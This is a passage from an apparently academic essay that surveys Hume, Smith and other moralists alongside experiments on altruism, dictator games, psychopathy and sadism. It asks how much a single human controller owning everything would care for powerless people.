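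Hume argues against the egoists by looking for cases in which private and public interest diverge. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he notes that we admire generous people who lived two thousand years ago, and even generous enemies whose virtue harms us. He also argues that politicians couldn't have invented all moral feeling, because people with no natural sense of right and wrong wouldn't have understood moral words. Finally, he suggests that no man out walking would tread as willingly on another's gouty toes as on the pavement, if he had no quarrel with him. But stepping around the toes requires no sacrifice, so the example suggests only that a stranger's pain has some weight, not how much.

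Arthur Schopenhauer, in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), made compassion the source of all moral worth. He recognised three basic motives: egoism, the desire for one's own good; malice, the desire for another's harm; and compassion, the desire for another's good. When we feel compassion, he argued, we know throughout that the other person is the one in pain, and we feel the pain as theirs, yet it moves us as directly as our own. He therefore rejected the idea that compassion works by our mistakenly imagining ourselves in the sufferer's place. He found compassion so mysterious that he explained it metaphysically, arguing that people are separate only in the world as it appears to us, though his description of compassion could be accurate even if this explanation is wrong.

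Schopenhauer didn't expect compassion to outweigh egoism and malice very often. He thought everyone has all three motives, but in vastly unequal proportions that are fixed at birth. He had no doubt that most people, if they had to choose between their own destruction and that of the rest of the world, would save themselves. Because compassion also comes and goes, he thought a decent person needs firm principles, which he compared to a reservoir that stores what compassion supplied earlier and releases it when the spring is dry.

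### Limited generosity

The others who defended human kindness made similar admissions. Hutcheson compared benevolence to gravity, which perhaps extends to every body in the universe but grows stronger as the distance shrinks. Butler laments in the preface to his sermons that people "have so little regard for the good of others". In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*, he says that the universe, mankind and even one's country are too large for creatures like us to love, so the commandment is to love one's neighbour, meaning the people who come within our notice, acquaintance and influence. A controller's influence reaches everyone alive, but she will never meet most of them, so her influence and her acquaintance no longer cover the same people.

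Hume says people have "limited generosity", meaning that they are generous mainly to those close to them. Few people, he says, love any one person more than themselves, but almost everyone's kind affections together outweigh their selfish ones. The master of a household, for instance, usually spends most of his fortune on his wife and children. If Hume is right, care for others makes up more than half of most people's values. But because nearly all of it goes to family and friends, he thinks it is almost as bad for a large society as the narrowest selfishness. For example, a father who would never cheat a stranger for his own sake may do it for his daughter.

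Hume argued that benevolence to strangers is too weak to stop people from taking one another's possessions, and that self-interest restrains them instead. Each person sees that he will keep more of what he has if everyone leaves everyone else's possessions alone. People fall into this practice without a formal promise, as two men in a rowboat fall into pulling the oars together, and justice and property begin with it. The arrangement works only among people who can hurt each other or withhold something from each other.

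Sympathy also creates a difficulty for Hume's theory. He says that moral approval comes from sympathy, yet sympathy is stronger towards friends than strangers, and people give the same approval to the same virtues in China as in England. He answers that we correct for distance. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. In the same way, a man may love his hard-working servant more than Marcus Brutus and still call Brutus the better man, because he knows how he would feel if Brutus stood as near. To judge someone's character, we take the *general point of view*, which means setting aside our own position and sympathising with the people who deal with that person.

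Hume says that this correction mostly changes our judgments and our language, so it may not extend the controller's concern to strangers. People seldom "heartily love what lies at a distance from them", he writes, and the passions don't readily follow the correction. In his example, a badly built house may displease me because it is uncomfortable for its owner, and yet I may refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Similarly, the woman with the farms could sincerely agree that a ruler who lets her people starve is wicked, feel some real disapproval of herself, and still refuse to help.

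### The finger and the earthquake

Smith supposes that an earthquake swallows the whole empire of China, and considers how a humane man in Europe would take the news. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade. Then he would return to his business or pleasures as calmly as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake*, a scholarly chapter on the passage, notes that Smith gives the man no personal tie to China in order to ask how news alone can affect sympathy, and that he wrote less than a decade after an earthquake destroyed Lisbon.

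Smith then asks whether the man would sacrifice the hundred million people to save his finger. He says that human nature is horrified at the thought, and that the world has never produced a villain capable of it. This is puzzling, because losing the finger would upset the man more than their deaths. A controller who gives each stranger 10⁻¹⁶ of the weight she gives herself counts a hundred million deaths as 10⁻⁸ as bad as her own, so she would make the trade if losing a finger were even a ten-millionth as bad for her as dying. Smith's humane man might well have made it too if care for others had been all that held him back.

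Smith argues that reason, principle and conscience stop him, rather than "the soft power of humanity" or the "feeble spark of benevolence". He describes conscience as a man within the breast who judges us as an impartial spectator would. This man tells us that we are only one of the multitude, in no respect better than anyone else, and that if we prefer ourselves so blindly, others may properly resent and abhor us. Smith adds that on such occasions we are generally moved by the love of what is honourable and noble, and of the dignity of our own characters, which is stronger than the love of mankind.

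This counts both for and against relying on powerful people's values. It suggests that people without control have some protection that an estimate of the controller's sympathy would miss. But it also means that someone's refusal to commit an atrocity is poor evidence that they care about the victims, because they may just want to avoid doing wrong themselves.

Conscience also requires less of him than it may seem to. It forbids him to kill the hundred million, but he may sleep soundly after they die, and Smith elsewhere mocks moralists who want us to be miserable because strangers are suffering. Smith thinks people may be forced to be just but not to be beneficent. Someone with such a conscience would be a safe neighbour, because people he leaves alone can grow their own food. But the woman with the farms owns all the land, so she could leave everybody alone and still starve them. Whether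 her conscience would protect them depends on whether she sees keeping them off the land as injuring them or merely as withholding a gift.

Smith thinks we learn to judge ourselves by living among people who judge us, and he warns that our moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when indulgent, partial spectators are nearby and impartial ones are far away. His example is war between nations, where the neutral countries are too distant for anyone to notice their opinion. A controller surrounded by people who depend on her might have no impartial spectators.

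### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume put the problem most directly in the section on justice in his second *Enquiry*. He tries to show that justice exists only because it is useful, by imagining situations in which it would be useless. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everyone with more than they could want, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, which he thinks affectionate families come close to doing. In a famine or a shipwreck, people may take what they need to live, and a good man who falls among bandits must seize any sword he can find.

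In Hume's paradise, property and protection are pointless because the fruit is within everyone's reach, and if somebody takes my apple I can pick another. If one woman owns the orchard, everyone else needs her permission to eat, so property and protection still matter to them however much fruit there is. People would be in the same position if a controller had advanced machines that could produce plenty for everybody.

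He then supposes that a species of creatures lives mixed in with human beings. They are rational, but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they can't resist at all, and could never, even under the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume draws several conclusions:

- The laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently.
- We would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them.
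- They could have no rights or property against us, and must give up at once whatever we want.
- Our dealings with them would not count as society, which requires some degree of equality, but as command on one side and obedience on the other.

Hume imagines rational creatures too weak to resist us. He writes that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", and that our compassion and kindness are the only check on what we do to them.

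This is very close to the position of people living under a controller. The creatures can reason, so they know what they want and what is happening to them, but they have no leverage. Hume grants their masters ordinary human kindness and concludes that the creatures would be treated gently for as long as that kindness lasted. The philosopher Philip Pettit would call their condition domination even if no master ever mistreated them.

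Hume's creatures are better off than the controller's subjects in one respect, because they live among many masters, who may disagree about how to treat them. Hume thinks something like this has helped women. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to a kind of slavery and denied them property, and men acting together are strong enough to keep this up. But women can commonly break up this confederacy by charming its members one at a time, and so come to share in the rights of society. The controller's subjects could not divide their rulers this way, because they have only one.

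He says that human beings plainly stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals. Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans overestimated their superiority. Still, this is his only example of one people nearly powerless against another, and the Europeans did not give them the gentle treatment he had just called a duty.

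Thomas Reid, the most important of Hume's early Scottish critics, thought the passage refuted Hume's whole theory. In *Is justice a natural virtue or an artificial one?* (1788), Reid says he would have thought it uncharitable to attribute such a view to Hume if Hume had not stated it himself. On Hume's view, the creatures have no rights because they have no power to defend themselves, which Reid thinks amounts to Hobbes's doctrine that right comes from power. He thinks Hume wrongly reduced justice to property and contracts. A person can also be injured in their body, family, liberty or reputation, and everyone who understands what an injury is has the idea of justice before any convention.

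Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that a theory which bases justice on rough equality of power leaves out animals and people with serious disabilities. David Gauthier accepts nearly that conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from mutual advantage and excludes those with nothing to offer. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that the problem arises even for people who are not completely powerless. Hume says that rules of female chastity arise from the voluntary conventions of men, and Baier asks whether those conventions served women's interests at all.

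Hume's defenders reply that he uses "justice" narrowly, for the rules of property and promises, and that he never says we may abuse the creatures. Writing about animals in *Fellow Creatures*, Robert Causey (2015) goes further and argues that the general point of view could supply "something like justice" for those whom Hume excludes. This idea has a good basis in Hume, who thinks we should judge a master's character by sympathising with those he deals with. The master deals with the creatures every day, and they would benefit enormously from secure property. When Hume says that the restraints of justice would be "totally useless" because no inconvenience ever results from the masters' power, he must mean no inconvenience to the masters, but his own account of moral approval gives him no reason to leave out inconvenience to the creatures.

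On this reading, the critics have answered only one of the passage's two claims. They make a strong case that the masters would wrong the creatures by robbing them, but they don't show that the masters would have any selfish reason to stop. Hume thought self-interest was what first led people to respect property. Smith offers a different motive. He thinks our sense of injustice starts from the victim's resentment, and that we can feel this resentment on behalf of victims who can't make anyone fear them, as we do for a murdered man who can no longer feel it himself. Masters who learned to feel it for the creatures would have a reason to leave the creatures' possessions alone even when they felt no pity, though the creatures would still have no remedy against a master who never learned to.

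## Experiments on whether people care about others, and how much

Hutcheson replied to Mandeville that people who only wanted to stop feeling bad would leave instead of helping, and the American psychologist Daniel Batson ran a long series of experiments to test whether they do. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern, a feeling of sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, makes people want to help for that person's sake. The egoist alternative is Mandeville's view that people help to relieve their own distress.

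### The chance to leave

The two accounts lead to different predictions when leaving is easy. Someone who wants relief takes the easiest way of getting it, so she should help less often if she can walk out. But walking out doesn't help someone who wants the victim to be all right, because the victim is still in trouble.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) describe Batson's best-known test, from 1981. Each subject watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The broadcast was actually a tape, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and an assistant suggested that the subject might be willing to take Elaine's place.

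Batson's group varied two things. They told some subjects that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the others that they could go. They also gave each subject a questionnaire on values and interests, supposedly Elaine's, with answers either very like the subject's own or very different, because people feel more empathy for someone similar. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

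| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, the subjects behaved as Mandeville would expect. Most of them took her place if they would otherwise have had to watch, but only two of the eleven who could leave did so (18 per cent). When she seemed similar, nearly all of them took her place either way. The experiment was small, with 44 subjects, all of them women, but Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments with a different kind of need and another way of making escape easy.

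In one experiment the pattern didn't hold, as Batson's group expected. They told subjects that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even subjects who reported a lot of empathy then mostly helped only when they couldn't easily leave. This is compatible with altruism, since a person can want to spare Elaine but want even more to avoid pain themselves. But it means that in most people, the altruistic desire Batson found was too weak to outweigh a series of painful shocks.

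An egoist can answer that leaving the room doesn't end the distress, because Batson's high-empathy subjects may have expected to go on thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy subjects thought it would be to escape the thought of the victim as well as the sight. Empathy was still associated with helping when subjects thought escaping both would be fairly easy. Other experiments by Batson's group ruled out fear of disapproval as the motive, because high-empathy subjects helped just as readily when they believed nobody would find out.

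Doris and colleagues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think this case is strong but unfinished. Nobody has systematically tested whether subjects help because they believe God is watching, and keeping their choices secret in the laboratory would not rule that out. Small samples are another worry with experiments this old, though a preregistered 2018 online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues unambiguously supported the link between empathy and helping.

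So the theory that everyone is an egoist also looks false on experimental grounds. But the results in the table are less reassuring about the woman with the farms, because she can nearly always leave or have the hungry people moved out of sight, and most of the people who depend on her live very differently from her. Under the matching conditions in the experiment, two of eleven people helped.

### Helping others as part of oneself

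Another objection is that empathetic people who help even when they could leave are still not being selfless. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that taking another person's point of view makes people see more of themselves in that person, a feeling they called *oneness*. If I see part of myself in my sister, then I am partly helping myself when I help her.

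In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would offer. The options ranged from nothing to a rent-free home, and included an apartment guide and a few hours of driving around. They rated their sympathy, sadness and distress. They also rated their oneness with the person, by picking one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and by saying how far they would use "we" to describe the two of them.

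Sympathy predicted helping, as Batson would expect, and it still did after Cialdini and colleagues accounted for sadness and distress. Once they also accounted for oneness, sympathy no longer significantly predicted helping. Oneness alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping, compared with less than half of 1 per cent for sympathy alone. They found the same pattern when they asked about orphaned children and about a stranded person who needed a phone.

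Batson's group replied in the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as methodological flaws in this work, and found that sympathy clearly did affect helping. Cialdini's group still disagreed. In *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, they reanalysed old data, added new data, and concluded that oneness motivates help that demands a lot of the helper, while empathy alone produces superficial help at best.

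Doris and colleagues make a more basic objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that helping someone is selfish in the relevant sense only if the helper believes that she and the person she helps are the same person, as when a woman of thirty saves money for herself at seventy. Overlapping circles don't measure that belief, and someone who held it about a person in another body would be deluded. A student who says "we" about her sister, and would take her in, seems to be reporting that they are close, and it is hard to see why closeness should make her help selfish.

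This seems right to me as logic about the word "selfish", but

 the oneness results still matter for people without control. In the first study, students offered near strangers help that averaged somewhere between an apartment guide and a few hours of driving. They offered friends and relatives more than a place to stay until they found a new home. Reported sympathy rose much less steeply with closeness than help did. Miyazono and Inarimori (2021), in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, suggest that the merging of self and other is best understood as identifying with a group, which motivates people to help its other members. The experiments in *Empathy-motivated helping* fit this, since empathy increased people's willingness to help more when the other person belonged to their own cultural group, and even when the groups were ones the experimenters had just made up. A controller's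 care might be perfectly sincere and still depend on whom she thinks of as "we".

### How much people give away

Batson's subjects could only help or refuse, so we can learn little from his experiments about how much people care. Dictator games measure this better, because a player can give away any share of the money. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, players gave away about 28 per cent. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half, and 5 per cent gave everything. Those who gave anything gave more than 40 per cent on average, well above the overall mean.

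A gift of $3 out of $10 could come from a stable concern for the other player or from a vague wish to behave decently. To tell these apart, Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving. Each subject divided tokens several times, and a token could be worth three times as much to the other player as to the subject, or a third as much. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, tests whether choices are consistent. If someone chooses division A when B is available, she shouldn't later choose B when A is available and costs less. Someone who passes the test chooses as if she were maximising a single utility function that includes the other player's money.

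Andreoni and Miller report that over 98 per cent of subjects passed, if very small slips count as passes. Eckel (2021), in a review also titled *Giving according to GARP*, says the result shows that people's gifts respond to price and to how much they have in much the way their purchases do. A selfish player passes easily by keeping everything each time, so the result is informative mainly about the other players.

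Andreoni and Miller sorted their subjects by which of three simple rules each came closest to following:

- About 47 per cent were closest to selfish, and roughly half of these kept every token every time.
- About 30 per cent tried to leave both players with equal amounts, whatever the price.
- About 22 per cent tried to make the total as large as possible, so they gave a lot when a token was worth more to the other player and kept nearly everything when it was worth less.

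Later experiments with other subjects found the same types, though fewer people made perfectly consistent choices. By any ordinary standard, people in the second and third groups care about others roughly equally, but they would run the world very differently. The second group would share the farms out evenly, while the third would put them to whatever use produced the most and might not mind who ended up with the output.

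Dictator games usually involve small sums, and people may be less generous with sums that would change their lives. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. People who had to announce their spending on Twitter were about as generous as people who kept it private. But most of the money spent on others went to people the recipients already knew, and having just received a gift from strangers may well have made the recipients more generous.

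### Pain instead of money

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, measured how much money people would give up to spare a stranger pain. They put 160 people into anonymous pairs and made one person in each pair the decider, who repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the stranger in the other half.

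Deciders gave up about 20 pence per shock to spare themselves and about 40 pence per shock to spare the stranger. Taken literally, these amounts mean that a stranger's pain counts for twice as much as one's own. People don't generally weigh one another this way, because if they did, they would spend most of their lives and income relieving strangers' pain.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) found a better explanation in *Harm to Self Outweighs Benefit to Others in Moral Decision Making*. They replicated the result, then added choices in which the decider took the shocks and the stranger got the money. People would give up money to avoid hurting a stranger for profit, but they were very unwilling to accept pain to make a stranger richer. This looks much like the conscience of Smith's humane man, which forbade harm without requiring help. The 40 pence is then mostly what people pay to avoid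 being someone who hurts others for money, and only partly a measure of their concern for the stranger.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

People in a dictator game know that a researcher is watching, and they have just received money with an odd request to consider giving some away. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues had dictators leave money in envelopes so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. Giving fell by about half, and nearly two thirds of the dictators gave nothing.

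Dictators give more when the recipient is less anonymous. In *What's in a Name?*, Charness and Gneezy (2008) found that average gifts rose from 18 to 27 per cent when dictators learned the recipient's family name. When Bohnet and Frey (1999) let dictators see the recipient and hear a little about them, the average rose to about half, and about 40 per cent of dictators gave away more than half.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List varied only the dictator's options. In the basic version, both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 and could share it. In this version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything. When they could take up to $5, only 10 per cent gave anything, over 60 per cent took money, and over 40 per cent took the full $5.

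A player with a fixed concern for the stranger who gives $2 when taking is impossible should still give $2 when taking is allowed, because she likes the new options less than giving $2. List's players evidently took the range of options as a hint about what was expected of them. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the basic game, but it looks fairly decent when players can also take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust with one important exception. Engel had reported that a take option made no significant difference, but they found that it reduced giving substantially.

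In another version, List had both players work for their money first. About two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took anything. Respect for other people's earnings restrained them better than generosity did, but it can do little for people who start with nothing because the controller already owns everything.

*Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (Winking and Mizer, 2013) tested whether people share outside the laboratory. At a bus stop in Las Vegas, an accomplice told a stranger that he was late for the airport and had no time to cash his casino chips, then gave the stranger the chips. A second accomplice stood nearby. In some cases the first accomplice also suggested that the stranger could share the chips with the second. None of the people who were unaware of the experiment shared any chips. People who were told they were in an experiment gave about as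 much as students do in laboratories.

This is strong evidence that a typical dictator-game gift depends on being asked to consider giving, but weak evidence that people don't care about strangers. The man at the bus stop had no visible need, and few people who care about others would think they ought to split a windfall with whoever is standing closest. Someone who kept the chips might have bought a hungry man lunch an hour later. Still, the 28 per cent in Engel's data reflects how people respond to an invitation to share more than how much they value strangers, and a controller may never get such an invitation from anyone she has to listen to.

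### Whether nearly everyone cares

Most of these players were students in rich countries, but the claim about human values is meant to cover everyone. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran the dictator game in fifteen populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers, with a stake of one day's local wage. The average gift ranged from about a quarter of the stake among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, to nearly half in a small town in Missouri.

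People gave more where they bought more of their food in markets. *Social preferences across different populations* compares this with Engel's finding that gifts are larger in less developed societies. The two findings seem to conflict, since markets and development usually go together. The conflict may arise partly because experiments in rich countries mostly use students, who tend to give less than other adults, so Engel was partly comparing undergraduates with villagers. If trading in markets teaches people to deal fairly with strangers, the size of these gifts depends partly on local custom, which can change over the long future that the argument about control covers.

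In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured altruism by asking how much of an unexpected sum, equivalent to 1,000 euros, a person would give to a good cause, and how willing the person was to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. They picked these questions because the answers had predicted choices about real money in an earlier experiment in Germany. Altruism varied between countries, but far more between people in the same country. The kindness of a person who controlled the future would therefore depend more on their personality than on where they came from.

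People can say in a survey that they care about others without giving anything up, so how they behave when nobody seems to be checking is better evidence. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a clear plastic case containing business cards with the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time if the wallet had no money in it, and 51 per cent if it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried $94, the figure rose to 72 per cent.

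Employees were more likely to report wallets that held more money. A selfish employee would do the opposite, because a fuller wallet is more worth keeping. Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and to a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief, which grows with the amount. They could partly separate the two motives because most wallets also held a key, which is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else. Leaving the key out reduced the reporting rate by about nine percentage points. An employee gains nothing by keeping a key, so this difference is the clearest sign in the study that people cared about the owner. It is much smaller than the share of employees who never wrote to the owner, even though writing took only a few minutes.

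### Infants and small children

If children cared for others before their parents could teach them to, custom would be a less likely explanation for that care. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the babies could then reach for either the second or the third shape, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the one that had helped.

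This became one of the most famous results in child psychology, but it has held up badly. In the ManyBabies 4 project, Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 567 infants who gave usable results, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, 49 per cent chose the helper, as expected by chance. The replication used animated films instead of wooden puppets, which might explain some of the difference, but a preference as strong as the one in the original study ought to have been at least partly detectable. In any case, liking a helper is different from wanting to help, so neither study bears closely on whether people are born caring about others.

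The evidence from toddlers is better. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006), an adult dropped a clothes peg out of reach, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full, in front of eighteen-month-olds. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, without praise or reward. *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) examined motive by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils shrank about as much when they watched somebody else help an adult as when they did it themselves, but stayed wide when nobody helped. Butler had used the same kind of case, in which somebody else does the helping, against Hobbes.

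By eighteen months, though, children have often seen people help each other, and these children helped a friendly adult in the same room and gave up almost nothing to do so. The results make it more likely that some concern for others is a normal part of human development, but they don't show that this concern extends to people the child will never meet.

### From these results to a controller's weight

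The allocation model requires a value for a, the weight that a controller gives to everyone else combined. The share that someone gives away in a dictator game depends on both a and γ, so a can't be read directly from it. A player who gives away 28 per cent puts about 0.39 times as much weight on the stranger as on herself if γ is 1, 0.15 times as much if γ is 2, and 0.62 times as much if γ is 0.5.

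Andreoni and Miller's estimates are the best candidates, because varying the price of giving let them separate the weight on the other player from γ. They fitted the same kind of utility function as the model's to subjects who only roughly matched one of the three types. The nearly selfish gave the other player about 24 per cent of the total weight (γ around 0.4), the equalisers gave 35 per cent (γ around 1.35), and those who maximised the total payoff gave 42 per cent (γ around 0.3).

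Suppose a controller had one of these pairs of numbers and split her weight for others among ten billion people. The equaliser would leave them, in total, more than 200 times as much as she kept. The other two would leave them effectively nothing, including the one who gave others the most weight, because she hardly minds how unequal the result is. These forecasts are not credible, because they extrapolate from choices about a few dollars to a whole planet. They also assume that the concern a subject felt for one person would be divided among billions. If each person got that much concern instead, all three controllers would give away almost everything.

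The subjects probably treated the $10 as a separate pot with its own rules of fair sharing, rather than weighing their overall welfare against a stranger's. A student with a few thousand dollars in the bank is barely richer after winning $10, so a dollar is worth nearly the same to her before and after. If the recipient is about as well off as she is, the model implies that she should keep the whole $10 unless she cares about the stranger almost as much as about herself. Yet most people give some and keep some. We don't know what their sharing rules would imply for someone who owns everything.

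The other results measure a less directly. Crockett's 40 pence is largely a price for not doing harm, and Batson's table shows what proportion of people helped, not how strongly they cared. List's game and the Las Vegas bus stop experiment give reason not to take the higher figures at face value, but a result of zero in either doesn't mean a weight of zero. No experiment here made helping inexpensive enough to move someone who gives strangers a millionth of the weight she gives herself. She would have kept every dollar and casino chip and been counted as perfectly selfish. The third of players who give nothing may therefore include many people with the faint care that the argument about control relies on, and these experiments can't distinguish them from people with none.

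## Ill will, and people who lack sympathy

Dictator games can't detect ill will, because the usual rules only let players give. A player who would enjoy seeing the stranger lose money keeps the whole $10, and so does a player who has no feelings about the stranger. The difference would matter a great deal to someone living under a controller. If the woman with the farms gives a man no weight, he gets whatever she has no use for. If she gives him a negative weight, she will use resources to make his life worse, and she may even feed him so that he lives to suffer.

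Faint goodwill can matter because rich people barely miss the money they spend on kindness, but the same is true of money spent on cruelty. Suppose a woman dislikes her neighbour just enough to pay one cent to ruin his day, and then becomes a thousand times as rich without disliking him any more. If γ is 1, a dollar is now worth a thousandth as much to her, so she would pay $10. If γ is 2, she would pay $10,000.

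Ill will is more dangerous in a controller who has everything she wants for herself, because she will act on the faintest ill will as readily as on the faintest goodwill. If her concern for one man is negative by one part in a trillion, she will spend some of her surplus on hurting him unless another wish outweighs this one. Whether she wishes him well or ill then matters much more than how strongly she wishes it.

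### What psychopathy takes away

Psychopaths are the most obvious exceptions to the claim that nearly everyone cares about others. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described them as people who seem normal, charming and intelligent, but who have shallow feelings, can't love, and feel no remorse or shame. He thought many of them never commit a crime.

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Their estimates depend heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy and whom they tested:

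| | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R) or its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workplaces | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The PCL-R is the standard instrument in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores them from 0 to 40, usually counting 30 or more as psychopathy. Its designers developed it with prisoners, and some of its items concern juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so it could miss a callous person who has avoided trouble with the law. The other instruments are mostly questionnaires. Three of the studies counted people as psychopaths if they scored more than two standard deviations above the norm, so their results depend partly on that cutoff. Sanz-García,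 Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried six definitions on 682 people and found low prevalence with all of them.

All the overall estimates imply that the great majority of people are not psychopaths. It is unclear how much concern for others a psychopath lacks. In the larger study, Sanz-García and colleagues review evidence that mostly favours treating psychopathy as an extreme form of ordinary personality, with no sharp boundary. None of these instruments tests whether someone gives others a weight of exactly zero. A person who scored 32 on the PCL-R might still give everyone else a total weight of one millionth, which is sometimes enough to lead that person to feed the world.

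Lacking sympathy is also different from wanting to hurt people. Psychologists generally find that psychopaths harm people as a means to something else. A psychopathic controller might clear a village to build a palace without regret, but she would have no reason to pursue the villagers after they left. They would still be in great danger, because she owns all the land and wouldn't mind if they starved.

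### People who enjoy cruelty

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for people who want to hurt others. They gave 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. The students who chose to kill dropped bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder and heard a crunch, though a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27 per cent chose to kill and another 27 per cent chose to help. These choices alone are weak evidence of a wish to hurt, since many people would rather kill a bug than clean a toilet. But students who had agreed more with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose killing. Among these students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those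 who did another job.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. Their supposed opponent always chose not to blast them. When blasting took no effort, students who scored high on sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Other students first had to count letters in nonsense text each time they wanted to blast the opponent. After Buckels and colleagues accounted for the other traits, only sadism predicted who would do this tedious work. This is the study's best evidence that sadists value harm for its own sake, but it comes from 39 people and is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

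Even if the result is right, it should give little reassurance to people under a controller. It suggests that psychopaths would hurt an innocent person when it is easy but wouldn't go to any trouble to do it. Almost everything is easy for a controller with machines to do her work, so she could act on a desire to be cruel that would be too weak to make a student count letters for the chance to hurt someone.

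Sadism is probably more than a lack of sympathy. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people who scored higher on a measure of "affective sadism" were more willing to inflict the kinds of emotional harm they had read about, even after the researchers controlled for empathy. Screening out people with low empathy would therefore miss some who enjoy cruelty.

### Ill will in ordinary people

Many people will pay to make a stranger poorer, though most wouldn't agree that hurting people is exciting. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, had people bet in anonymous groups of four, and gave extra money to the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to "burn". Nobody could gain money by burning. In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of subjects paid to do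 it, and on average each person had nearly half of their earnings burned. The price made little difference until it reached 25 pence.

Much of this looks like envy or a sense of unfairness. Most subjects burned the money of the richest other person at least as heavily as that of the next richest, and those who had received no gifts seemed to care whether the others deserved their money. Those who had received gifts expected others to burn their money, and may have been retaliating in advance. But Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, found that almost half of subjects still burned money when only one randomly chosen person's decisions would take effect, so retaliation can't easily explain all of the burning. If people burn money mainly to pull down whoever is ahead, a woman who owns everything would lack that motive, because no one is ahead of her.

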